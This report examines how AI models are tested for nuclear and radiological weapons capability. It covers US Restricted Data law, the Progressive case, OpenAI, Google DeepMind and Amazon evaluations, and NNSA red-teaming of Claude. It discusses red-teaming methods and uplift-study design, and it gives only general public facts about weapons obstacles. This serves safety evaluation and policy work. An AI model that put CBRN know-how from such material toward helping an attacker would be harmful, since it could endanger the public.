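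OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the federal government has capabilities "that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in CBRN defence. This is the argument from secrecy again, but OpenAI now uses it to say who should assess the risk. If only the government can assess nuclear risk properly, a law that requires companies to write their own frameworks will leave all of those frameworks weak on nuclear weapons, however carefully the law defines the harm.

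## Why can a company not fully test nuclear risk by itself?

US law keeps many of the facts about building a nuclear weapon secret, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for demoting nuclear risk in 2025. This secrecy explains well why a company cannot measure the risk alone, but it is a weaker reason for having no threshold, because a government agency that knows the secrets could measure the risk.

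### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

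Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until an official decides to release it. Lawyers call this rule "born secret" or "born classified". The practice is older than the Act. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all atomic energy information was born classified in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and officials gave little thought to what they could release until around the end of the war.

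Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data would cover much of nuclear engineering, so officials work from narrower lists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), they presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret, and that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and the general effects of nuclear weapons are not. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides otherwise, but the director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified.

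The rules apply to anyone who produces such information, including a private company. "Born secret" overstates how automatic the process is, because the department can classify privately generated information only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides to do so in writing, and it must then announce the decision publicly. Even so, anyone who produces a document that might contain Restricted Data must have the department review it before release.

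Companies can apply for permission to hold Restricted Data under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*. The government must also approve the facilities where they keep it, under the Code's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees*, and each employee with access needs a clearance and training. An AI company could do this for a few of its staff, but they could not discuss what they learned with uncleared colleagues, who might include the people training the model or deciding whether to release it.

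### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government applied these rules to an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who worked from public sources and said that all his information was unclassified. The article, written for *The Progressive*, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February the magazine sent it to the Department of Energy and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, the government sued, and on 9 March a court temporarily blocked publication.

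Judge Robert Warren (1979) extended the ban later that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type used in American weapons. Some of Morland's material was already public, but Warren wrote that recognising the relevant facts and making the right guesses had taken expertise. He thought the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by steering it away from dead ends.

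The ban failed because other people published the information. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government gave up, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the case on 1 October. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Morland's article came out in November.

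The appeal court therefore never ruled on whether the government may suppress a secret that a private person has worked out from public sources. Government secrecy claims can also be hard to contest. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban, his written response was classified, so the defendants could not read it. An AI company that disputed a government finding about its model could be in the same position.

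### What a nuclear test needs

A test starts with a threat model, so the company has to know which steps in making a weapon are hard and where advice would save the most time. Public sources show that fissile material is the main obstacle. Ranking the smaller obstacles is much harder, because the critical details are secret, and so is much of what governments know about other countries' failures. Without that ranking, a company may test the wrong things.

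A test also needs questions with known correct answers. Where the public literature is reliable, a correct answer shows only that the model knows what someone could find in a good library. The company cannot tell which answer is right when published accounts conflict, as Warren found for the hydrogen bomb, and an answer key that resolved the conflict would itself be Restricted Data.

The company also needs people qualified to grade the model's answers. Many of the best-qualified people have had access to Restricted Data, and regulations forbid them to confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. The rule was written for publications, but the same concern applies to a chatbot's answers. A physicist without access can judge whether an answer is plausible, and can often spot a bad one, but only from public knowledge.

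Finally, the company has to keep a record of the results. Anyone holding a document that might contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level of secrecy it might require until a trained reviewer has checked it. A transcript of a model giving a dangerously good answer could be such a document, so a company would have the most trouble storing, sharing or publishing its most important results. The review can also be slow. If government reviewers have no guidance on a piece of information, the Office of Classification has up to 90 days to decide whether it is secret, a long time for a company that releases several models a year.

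Private tests can still cover part of the risk. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon had a specialist firm, Nemesys Insights, test its Nova models on radiological and nuclear subjects. The firm began with red-teaming on how people outside any government might acquire or use illicit materials, then evaluated the models' answers and ran uplift studies. Much of this work does not require knowing how to design a weapon.

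The definition of Restricted Data also does not, on its face, cover misuse of radioactive sources from hospitals or factories. A company can probably write and grade most radiological questions itself, although other rules may protect details such as how a particular site guards its material.

### When a grade gives away the answer

Suppose a model gives ten incompatible answers to a question about weapon design. Someone without access to secrets cannot tell which, if any, is correct. If a weapons scientist marks one of them correct, that person learns the answer, even though the scientist has only given a grade. For this reason, the regulations warn that commenting on information already in public can do more damage than the original publication. Staying silent only about the correct answers would also reveal them, so people with access have to avoid commenting on any of them.

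The *Progressive* case had the same problem. Warren's published findings described Morland's article as more accurate and comprehensive than anything in the public literature. By explaining why the article had to stay secret, the court revealed that it was largely correct.

Grades that are more useful to a developer also reveal more secret information. Engineers want to know which answers were right so they can build safeguards where the model is strong, but if they used those grades to train a model, they might teach it the secrets. An overall verdict is much safer, because learning that a model passed a hundred-question test reveals very little about any single answer, especially if the questions are also secret.

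Some kinds of feedback avoid the problem. When Anthropic worked with the NNSA on its nuclear classifier, the agency gave it warning signs at a classification level the company could handle, and checked whether the classifier had correctly labelled invented conversations as harmful or benign. These labels show that a subject is sensitive, but not whether a technical claim about it is true.

### Public facts and secret combinations

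A model can produce classified information even if its training data contains none. Under the regulations, officials can classify a document because it combines unclassified facts in a revealing way, or because it collects so many of them that the collection becomes sensitive. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Language models are trained on large amounts of public text and are often good at connecting information from different sources.

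Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that a model that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had worked only from public sources. If people could extract such information from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. The criminal penalties apply to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson think that developers who have publicly warned about nuclear risks would find it harder to deny that they had reason to believe this. If they are right, a company could increase its legal exposure by testing its models for nuclear risk.

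Their reading of the law is untested. The *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts, and the written decision required for private information would give a company another argument against their reading. They also acknowledge that secrecy may be the wrong tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that models know any nuclear secrets. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a nuclear classifier is pointless if the model never had access to such secrets. The *Progressive* case is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since Morland apparently worked out a secret without being given one. But he also interviewed scientists and government employees, and he knew what to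 ask them. Whether a model can do as well has to be tested, and a company without access to nuclear secrets might not recognise the right answer if its model found it.

### Why biology is easier to test

Most of the knowledge needed to test biological capabilities is published, and US law has no biological equivalent of Restricted Data. A company can hire one virologist to write questions and another to check the answers, then keep the answer key on its own servers. OpenAI already uses biological tests that experts wrote.

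Biologists can also check a model's answers by experiment. A company can ask volunteers to carry out related procedures with harmless organisms and see whether they succeed with the model's help. Nobody needs access to secrets to judge the result. Harmless procedures are only a proxy for dangerous ones, but the company can improve the tests and publish the method.

Secrecy currently obstructs only some biological tests, but it affects nearly every serious test of nuclear weapons knowledge. Biology's secrets include what governments know about other states' weapons programmes, and companies often withhold their own test questions. The difference between the two fields could shrink. In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish.

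### Does secrecy justify having no threshold?

The strongest argument against a threshold is that a company should not make a promise it cannot keep by itself. To decide whether each new model had crossed the threshold, it would depend on an agency that has no obligation to meet its release schedule, might not be able to explain its findings, and might stop cooperating. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* shows how quickly relations can break down. That order concerned the government's use of Anthropic's products, not its safety tests, but a company in a similar dispute might lose its only source of nuclear findings. It would then have to hold back its models indefinitely or release them in breach of its own policy.

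Giving AI companies nuclear secrets so they can test for misuse could make the companies targets for theft. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that moving sensitive data across a wider network of organisations gives attackers more targets.

The best argument for a threshold is that a company needs only an outside body's judgment of whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion requires that the company can "construct or adopt" suitable tests, so it can use tests written by others. The government had begun testing before OpenAI changed its framework. The NNSA had been testing a Claude model since April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, the White House's *Memorandum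 on Advancing the United States* told the Department of Energy to seek to develop rapid, systematic tests of nuclear and radiological risk within 120 days, including tests that used Restricted Data. Those tests may not have been ready by April 2025, but OpenAI could have written a threshold that would take effect once they were.

A company could state such a threshold briefly, by promising to apply its High safeguards if the NNSA told it that a model gave significant help with a nuclear weapon beyond what public sources offer. The agency would keep the questions, answers and grades and give the company only the verdict. Even the verdict might be sensitive, since publishing it could show attackers which model to steal, but the company could act on it without announcing the details.

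The company would also need a rule for when the agency gave no answer. It could use its own unclassified tests and the judgement of outside experts, and apply extra safeguards if those raised serious concern. Losing the government's cooperation would then make the assessment less certain but would not force the company to stop releasing models, which would answer most of the objection about relying on the government. Companies already make similar judgements about other risks, as OpenAI did over Astra's cyber capabilities.

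OpenAI already expects to consult the government if it finds a nuclear capability, and a threshold would turn that expectation into a commitment. Secrecy is a good reason to base the threshold on a government finding and to admit that the fallback is weak, but it does not justify leaving the threshold out. The scarcity of fissile material might justify omitting it, but that argument does not depend on secrecy.

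## What have published tests of nuclear and radiological knowledge found?

Published tests have found that AI models know a good deal of public nuclear science and can save specialists some time. Only one experiment has found that a model clearly improved non-experts' plans, and those plans were for a radiological attack. The nuclear part of that experiment covered obtaining fissile material, not building a weapon.

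### OpenAI's expert ratings

OpenAI published nuclear and radiological test results for at least four models in the months before it moved these risks to a research category. The fullest account is in the *o1 System Card* (2024), which covers a model that reasons at length before answering.

Nine specialists held open-ended conversations with a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited them for their experience in industry and government. The specialists learned the four risk levels of the 2023 framework, took a 20-question quiz on them, and then tested whether o1 could help with the steps of developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. Each conversation received a rating, and OpenAI sent any rated High or above to more experts for review.

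Of the 42 conversations, 32 were finally rated Low and 10 Medium. The specialists had at first rated four as High, but the reviewers lowered all of them. Medium meant useful help to existing experts, so o1 was judged to be of some use to them in about a quarter of the conversations. The released version refused every request that had led to a Medium or High rating, and OpenAI rated it Low for these weapons.

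OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes a larger test of the same kind on the company's next reasoning model. Scale, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testers, recruited ten experts, who held 123 conversations. They rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and eight High, and reviewers later lowered the eight High ratings to Medium or Low.

At least 44% of the o3-mini conversations were therefore rated Medium, nearly twice the share for o1, although o3-mini did worse than o1 on difficult questions about the same subjects. The gap is most likely because the two tests differed. OpenAI asked the second group to look for areas where the model could help, and the two groups may have had different standards. So the ratings are a poor way to compare models, but they are better for finding a serious problem, since one High rating that survived review would have been a strong warning.

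These ratings also measure an expert's opinion of a conversation rather than uplift. Nobody compared people who had the model with people who did not, a comparison OpenAI had planned for biology in its 2023 framework.

### What the question scores mean

OpenAI also gave its models two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The other has 87 harder questions that require calculations, connections between fields and tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up on the job.

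OpenAI reported some results as scores and others only as differences from another model. The two later sources in the table are OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card*. OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older model, for comparison.

| Model | 222 general questions | 87 expert questions | Expert conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
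| o1 | 20% better than GPT-4o | 70% | 42 |
| o3-mini | About the same as o1 | About 10% worse than o1 | 123 |
| Deep research | 77% | 74% | None reported |
| GPT-4.5 | About the same as o3-mini | 9% better than GPT-4o | None reported |

Deep research scored 3% better than o1 on the general questions. If OpenAI meant percentage points, o1 got about 74% and GPT-4o about 54%.

These numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no human scores for either set. For one of its biological tests, it reported that the median expert scored 57% and a consensus of experts 80%, so readers could see that o1 fell between the two. Without a similar comparison, a nuclear score of 74% could be better than most nuclear engineers would get, or much worse. OpenAI also did not state how many answer choices each question had, so readers do not know how well a model could do by guessing.

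A clear strength of Hecla's questions is that they are not online, so deep research could not look up the answer key while browsing, as it did with some cybersecurity puzzles. It could still find useful facts on the web, but a real user would do the same. However, keeping the questions private also prevents outside specialists from checking how good they are.

All the models except GPT-4o did about equally well on the general questions, even though deep research was far ahead of the others on many other tasks. The question set may have stopped distinguishing between good models by early 2025, perhaps because the remaining questions were very hard or a few of them were ambiguous.

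*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post about the earlier model o1-preview, argues that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. Choosing the right answer to OpenAI's expert questions is far easier than making a weapon, but a score of 70% or 74% is not a clear failure. High scores do not prove that a model is dangerous either, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge.

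OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the released version of each of the four models could not "meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. Each time, it added that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

The specialists' ratings supported that conclusion for o1 and o3-mini. For deep research and GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported only the question scores and added the argument about physical barriers, for which the tests provided no evidence. Seven weeks later, it used that argument to help explain the demotion.

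The scores may understate what the models could do. Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the published data did not reflect the model OpenAI released. He thought o1 did so unreasonably badly on many of the tests that he would not take them seriously. He was criticizing the o1 tests in general and may have been wrong about the nuclear ones. OpenAI accepts part of his point, describing its results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training could bring out abilities that its testers missed.

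### Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro includes separate findings on nuclear and radiological subjects. The report gives scores only for biology and chemistry questions, and it summarizes in writing what testers found on nuclear and radiological ones.

In the most informative test, experts red-teamed Gemini by working through attack scenarios one stage at a time. For each stage, they had a short summary of what someone could find on the internet without AI, and they tried to get Gemini to give a particular kind of attacker more useful help than that. Google DeepMind concluded that the model offered minimal uplift in all four CBRN fields to attackers with low to medium resources.

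For radiological, biological and chemical subjects, the model mainly saved time by summarising public information, and its answers lacked workable detail. Its nuclear answers were "generally accurate and actionable", but Google DeepMind judged the risk low because those answers contained little that was not already on the web.

That judgement depends on the quality of the internet summary. If specialists wrote it, they knew what to search for and which sources to trust. A beginner might take months to find the same material, or never find it, so the model would help them more than the comparison suggests. Google DeepMind counted time savings as a form of uplift but considered them too small to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

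Outside testers, whom Google DeepMind did not name, ran their own nuclear and radiological evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro. They rated its potential for misuse "moderate" on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic, and found its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind considered this consistent with its own results. It did not publish the number of testers, the number of tasks or the individual ratings, or say whether any testers had access to classified information, so outsiders have little basis for checking the findings.

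The tests also used an earlier version of the model. Google DeepMind ran limited further tests on the final version and found no reason to repeat the full set. It had no physical experiment on nuclear or radiological subjects to draw on, as the laboratory trial it cited, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund, was in biology.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier Google model, reached the CBRN alert threshold, the warning level below the critical one. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too, but after further analysis concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, but the two results are not directly comparable because Google DeepMind had since changed its method to focus more on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. The company did not say which of the four CBRN fields had triggered the alert for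 Deep Think.

Google published less about its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company had run its frontier safety tests but released only a quick summary with no details. The model reached no alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had not already reached.

### Where nuclear tests are missing

Some developers name nuclear weapons in their policies but do not test their models for nuclear capabilities. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) stated, "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities." xAI judged that its models generally posed a low risk of enabling malicious use, citing the strength of existing efforts to stop the spread of weapons. The company reported that the same model performed well above human experts in biology.

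The public question sets also focus heavily on biology. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which OpenAI used to test deep research's knowledge of biology. Its 3,668 questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but it has no nuclear section. Amazon used the biology and chemistry questions in its CBRN assessment of Nova Premier (*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, 2025).

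Experiments that compare people with and without a model are rarer still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) listed ten earlier studies of people using AI models for such tasks, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. The other, Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, mixed the four CBRN fields and found no significant uplift.

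### An experiment with a control group

Amazon's CBRN threshold refers to "material uplift", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) pointed out that Amazon never specified how much uplift counts as material. In a 2026 paper, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights proposed a definition and applied it to a model that had not yet been released. Nemesys Insights had earlier tested Amazon's Nova models on nuclear subjects.

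Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants across the four fields. The participants were meant to resemble attackers with little training. Those in the radiological group had taken at least one college course covering radiation but had not finished a relevant degree. Those in the nuclear group had taken at most two nuclear science courses, with no minimum. The researchers reasoned that introductory nuclear physics teaches little about weapons, and that no ordinary course teaches people to steal or smuggle fissile material.

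Each participant received a fictional role and a goal and wrote a plan for achieving it, without carrying any of it out. They worked in three groups:

- Group A spent the first day planning with an ordinary search engine, then returned on a second day to revise the plan with the model.
- Group B planned with a search engine on the first day and did not return.
- Group C planned with the model from the start and did not return.

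This design measures two kinds of uplift. *Generative uplift* is the benefit of having the model while writing a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. For nuclear plans, they compared 46 people with the model to 89 without it, and for radiological plans, 35 to 85. *Revisionist uplift* is the benefit of using the model to improve an existing plan. They measured it by comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

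Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Each plan had at least two technical graders, who scored its scientific accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and two operational graders with backgrounds in subjects such as terrorism or law enforcement. Both groups also estimated the probability that the plan as a whole, and each of its parts, would succeed. Another specialist stepped in when the scores were far apart.

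### How the threshold works

The researchers counted uplift as material if the plans' improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

They tested for significance at the usual 5% level with a Bonferroni correction, which guards against false alarms when researchers make many comparisons. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one would probably look significant by chance. The correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to reach 0.25%. The improvement also had to be at least 10% of the scale's range, which is about one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability estimate.

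Gupta and colleagues' method requires both generative and revisionist uplift to pass. In their results, they report material uplift for radiological plans but describe only the generative kind, and their recommendation for further work also mentions only generative uplift. It is therefore unclear whether the radiological result met their original rule.

The researchers added further tests, and a model had to pass all of them for an overall finding of uplift. At least 10% of the plans made with the model had to show instruction as good as an expert's, and the model had to give technical instructions in at least 70%. The plans also had to be reliable, which the researchers judged by comparing the graders' estimates of success with how often real plots and thefts had succeeded.

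| Measure | Threshold | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over a search engine | Significant, and at least 10% of the scale | Yes | No |
| Instruction at expert level | 10% of plans | 68% | 26% |
| Technical instruction from the model | 70% of plans | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | 7% radiological, 17% nuclear | 23% | 8% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 2% | 21% | Not part of the task |

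### What the radiological result shows

Radiological planning was the only one of the four fields in which the model exceeded every threshold. The model mainly improved the scientific and technical quality of plans that people wrote with it from the beginning. Technical graders gave these plans an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans that participants first wrote without the model and then revised. Gupta and colleagues found less cause for concern in biology, the field developers have tested most.

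This is the best published evidence of uplift for either kind of weapon, because it compares similar people with and without the model and the graders did not know who had used it. It also weighs against the idea that a model can add little to a radiological attack because such attacks take little expertise. But the participants had only hours to work. Someone without the model who had months to search the internet might close part of the gap, in which case the model would mainly have saved time.

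The reliability test adds less than it appears to. The thresholds for radiological attacks come from 42 known plots, three of which (7%) ended in the use of radioactive material. None caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the 2% figure on a single case with 50. More importantly, they compared the model-assisted plans with past plots, not with the plans that people wrote without the model. If the graders were generous, plans written with a search engine might also have exceeded 7%.

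The instruction measure is weak for a different reason. The researchers counted a conversation as technical instruction if it contained at least one word associated with instructions, such as "steps", and one scientific term, such as "gram". Almost any technical conversation would meet this test, and at least 96% of those in every field did.

After the test, the researchers added training data aimed at the weaknesses they had found and updated the filters that screen the model's conversations. They reported that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests, but did not publish the new scores. This suggests that ordinary users would now get less help. To show that the model had become harmless, researchers would have to test it with people determined to get around its safeguards, or with someone who had stolen the model and could retrain it.

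### What the nuclear result shows

The model gave no material uplift for nuclear plans. The graders put the plans' chance of success at 8%, less than half the threshold of about 17%. That threshold comes from 23 known cases in which high-risk nuclear material was stolen or passed into the wrong hands. Authorities recovered the material in all but four. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 39%, so 8% could be above or below the true rate. The records also leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

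The finding of no material uplift does not depend on this threshold, because it comes from comparing people with and without the model. The study's design makes the finding more convincing, because Group A had up to four extra hours on the second day and no group had that extra time without the model. Any improvement could therefore have come from the time alone, which would exaggerate revisionist uplift, but the nuclear plans still did not improve enough to count as material uplift.

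However, participants only planned how to obtain fissile material for one weapon and move it across a border. Many specialists see this as the main obstacle for a small group, and the industry is increasingly interested in it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) warned that AI might help attackers overcome the barriers that have made it hard to acquire nuclear material or sabotage nuclear facilities. The task did not test what the model could do for someone who already had the material.

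The researchers also excluded skilled people, because they wanted to know whether a model could enable someone who was not already a threat. For the same reason, the experiment does not cover governments with their own engineers and fissile material. The graders were not necessarily weapons specialists. A technical expert could qualify to grade nuclear and radiological plans through decades of work at a reactor, which is good preparation for judging how people handle radioactive material but less useful for judging weapons design.

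The nuclear planning results also raised some concern. Graders rated the instruction in 26% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's or better. Gupta and colleagues gave medium priority to finding out why the model had helped people reach expert level or better in an earlier calibration test.

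## How do US nuclear agencies test AI models and help filter their use?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified computing environment in 2024. In 2025, it helped Anthropic build a classifier to detect harmful conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic has published a few figures on the classifier but none on the tests. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and it is unclear whether the testing continued.

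### How the NNSA tests Claude

Anthropic says its formal partnership with the NNSA began in February 2024, and Axios reported that the agency's specialists had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also let them test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the agency on these evaluations.

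The testers need a secure system because a well-chosen question may reveal which part of making a weapon is hard, and a good answer may be Restricted Data. If they used Claude as ordinary customers do, their questions and its answers would pass through commercial servers. The NNSA instead worked with Claude in a top secret environment, so Anthropic never has to see secret questions. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare the model for government use.

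A top secret system is not automatically cleared for Restricted Data, which has its own rules. In mid-2026 the agency authorised a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, which a spokesperson called the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for this type of data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Smaller systems may have been approved before 2026, so it is unclear whether the testers in 2024 could type real weapons secrets into Claude. Experts who know the secrets can still judge an answer without entering anything classified, but they would have to avoid some of the most revealing questions.

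Anthropic had already released Claude 3 Sonnet when the pilot's red-teaming began, so a worrying result would have led it to change or withdraw a model that people were already using. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, five months before Axios described the testing. Sonnet was the middle-sized model of the Claude 3 family, so the agency did not start with the most capable one. Anthropic has said less about later models. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes the partnership but does not say whether the NNSA had tested that model.

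It is also unclear whether the NNSA tests Claude with or without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For its own biological red-teaming, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version without that training, but it has not said whether the NNSA receives one. Axios described the purpose of the NNSA's testing as making sure that Claude was not sharing dangerous information, which sounds closer to a test of the ordinary version. If so, a reassuring result could mean only that Claude refused to give information it was capable of providing.

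### Who sees the results

The NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not publish them.

| Who | What they have |
|---|---|
| NNSA | Its questions, Claude's answers and its experts' judgements |
| Anthropic | High-level metrics, guidance and a list of warning signs for the classifier |
| The public | The fact that the tests take place, and the classifier's scores |

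Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, so it depends heavily on this summary. Its safeguards engineers cannot see which answers worried the testers, though the NNSA's guidance can partly make up for this, as it did with the classifier.

The public has much less information. For biology, Anthropic's system card describes each test, the level that would cause concern and usually the model's score. In one virology test, Opus 4.5 scored about 48% and the average expert 22%. Readers can disagree about what that comparison means, but they can see the scores. The nuclear section is a single paragraph that could have read the same even if Claude had done alarmingly well.

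Secrecy explains why Anthropic cannot publish the questions or graded answers. It is a weaker reason for withholding the names of the models tested, whether testing took place before release, and whether the testers had a version that did not refuse requests. These facts would not help anyone build a weapon, although the NNSA might object that attackers could use a list of tested and untested models to choose which ones to try.

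In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its test findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. When it announced the classifier in August 2025, it promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic shared the test findings.

### Testing by other agencies and companies

The Commerce Department has its own testing body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let it test their models for national security risks before release. That November, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's laboratories joined. The taskforce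 covered nuclear and radiological security, among other subjects, so in principle it could have involved weapons laboratories in testing any company's model. The taskforce appears to have published little about its work since.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to lead unclassified evaluations. The Commerce Department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks CAISI should study, but not nuclear weapons, presumably because unclassified tests can examine little of the nuclear risk.

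CAISI took part in red-teaming Claude Opus 4.5 to find out whether the model could suggest accurate biological protocols or ideas for new biological threats. Anthropic lists no CAISI testing for nuclear risks.

OpenAI has not described anything like the NNSA's work with Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did not name the outside testers it used for nuclear and radiological subjects in 2025. Either company may have a classified arrangement that it cannot discuss. Almost all public evidence that an agency with weapons expertise has tested a commercial model for nuclear risk comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the work favourably.

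### Laboratories that use the models themselves

The nuclear laboratories are also customers of AI companies, and many announcements about the two are unrelated to testing models for danger. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two US laboratories that design nuclear warheads, would make Claude available to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff. The uses include research on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science.

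OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in January 2025, under which it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that it would review uses selectively, with advice from its own researchers who hold security clearances. Eleven weeks later, it gave secrecy as a reason for demoting nuclear risk in its safety framework. The arrangement shows that OpenAI already had some staff who could work with a nuclear laboratory on sensitive subjects, although a clearance does not give general access to Restricted Data, and advising a laboratory is different from testing a model.

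| Arrangement | Purpose | Who asks the questions |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Claude, from 2024 | Find out whether the model could help with weapons | Government specialists acting as adversaries |
| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in 2024 | Test for national security risks before release | Government testers |
| Lawrence Livermore and Claude, expanded in 2025 | The laboratory's own research | Laboratory staff |
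| Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and OpenAI, announced in 2025 | The laboratories' own research | Laboratory staff |
| NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud, 2026 | The agency's own classified work | NNSA staff |

A laboratory's satisfaction with a model is no evidence that the model is safe, because the laboratory wants the best possible answers, while a red team looks for answers the model should never give. It is also not good evidence that the model is dangerous, because weapons scientists have knowledge and equipment that an attacker would lack.

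The Energy Department oversees both Livermore, which uses Claude, and the NNSA, which has tested it for dangers. If laboratories come to rely on a company's model, their parent agency will find it more awkward to report that the model is dangerous, and the company will have more to lose from a bad result. No public evidence shows that these pressures have influenced any test, but outsiders would have difficulty noticing because the results are secret.

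Both kinds of work are expanding into classified systems. NNSA (2026) announced its Secret/Restricted Data cloud on 30 June, again with Amazon Web Services as the partner. The agency will use it for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for applying AI to scientific research. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, said at an Amazon conference that the government could no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years, because industry invests so much more in AI. Delays matter for testing too, because if moving a model into a secure cloud takes a year, the agency will always be testing an old one. The new cloud could shorten the delay, but the NNSA announced it for its own work and has not said that it will use it to test commercial models for misuse.

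### The dispute with the Trump administration

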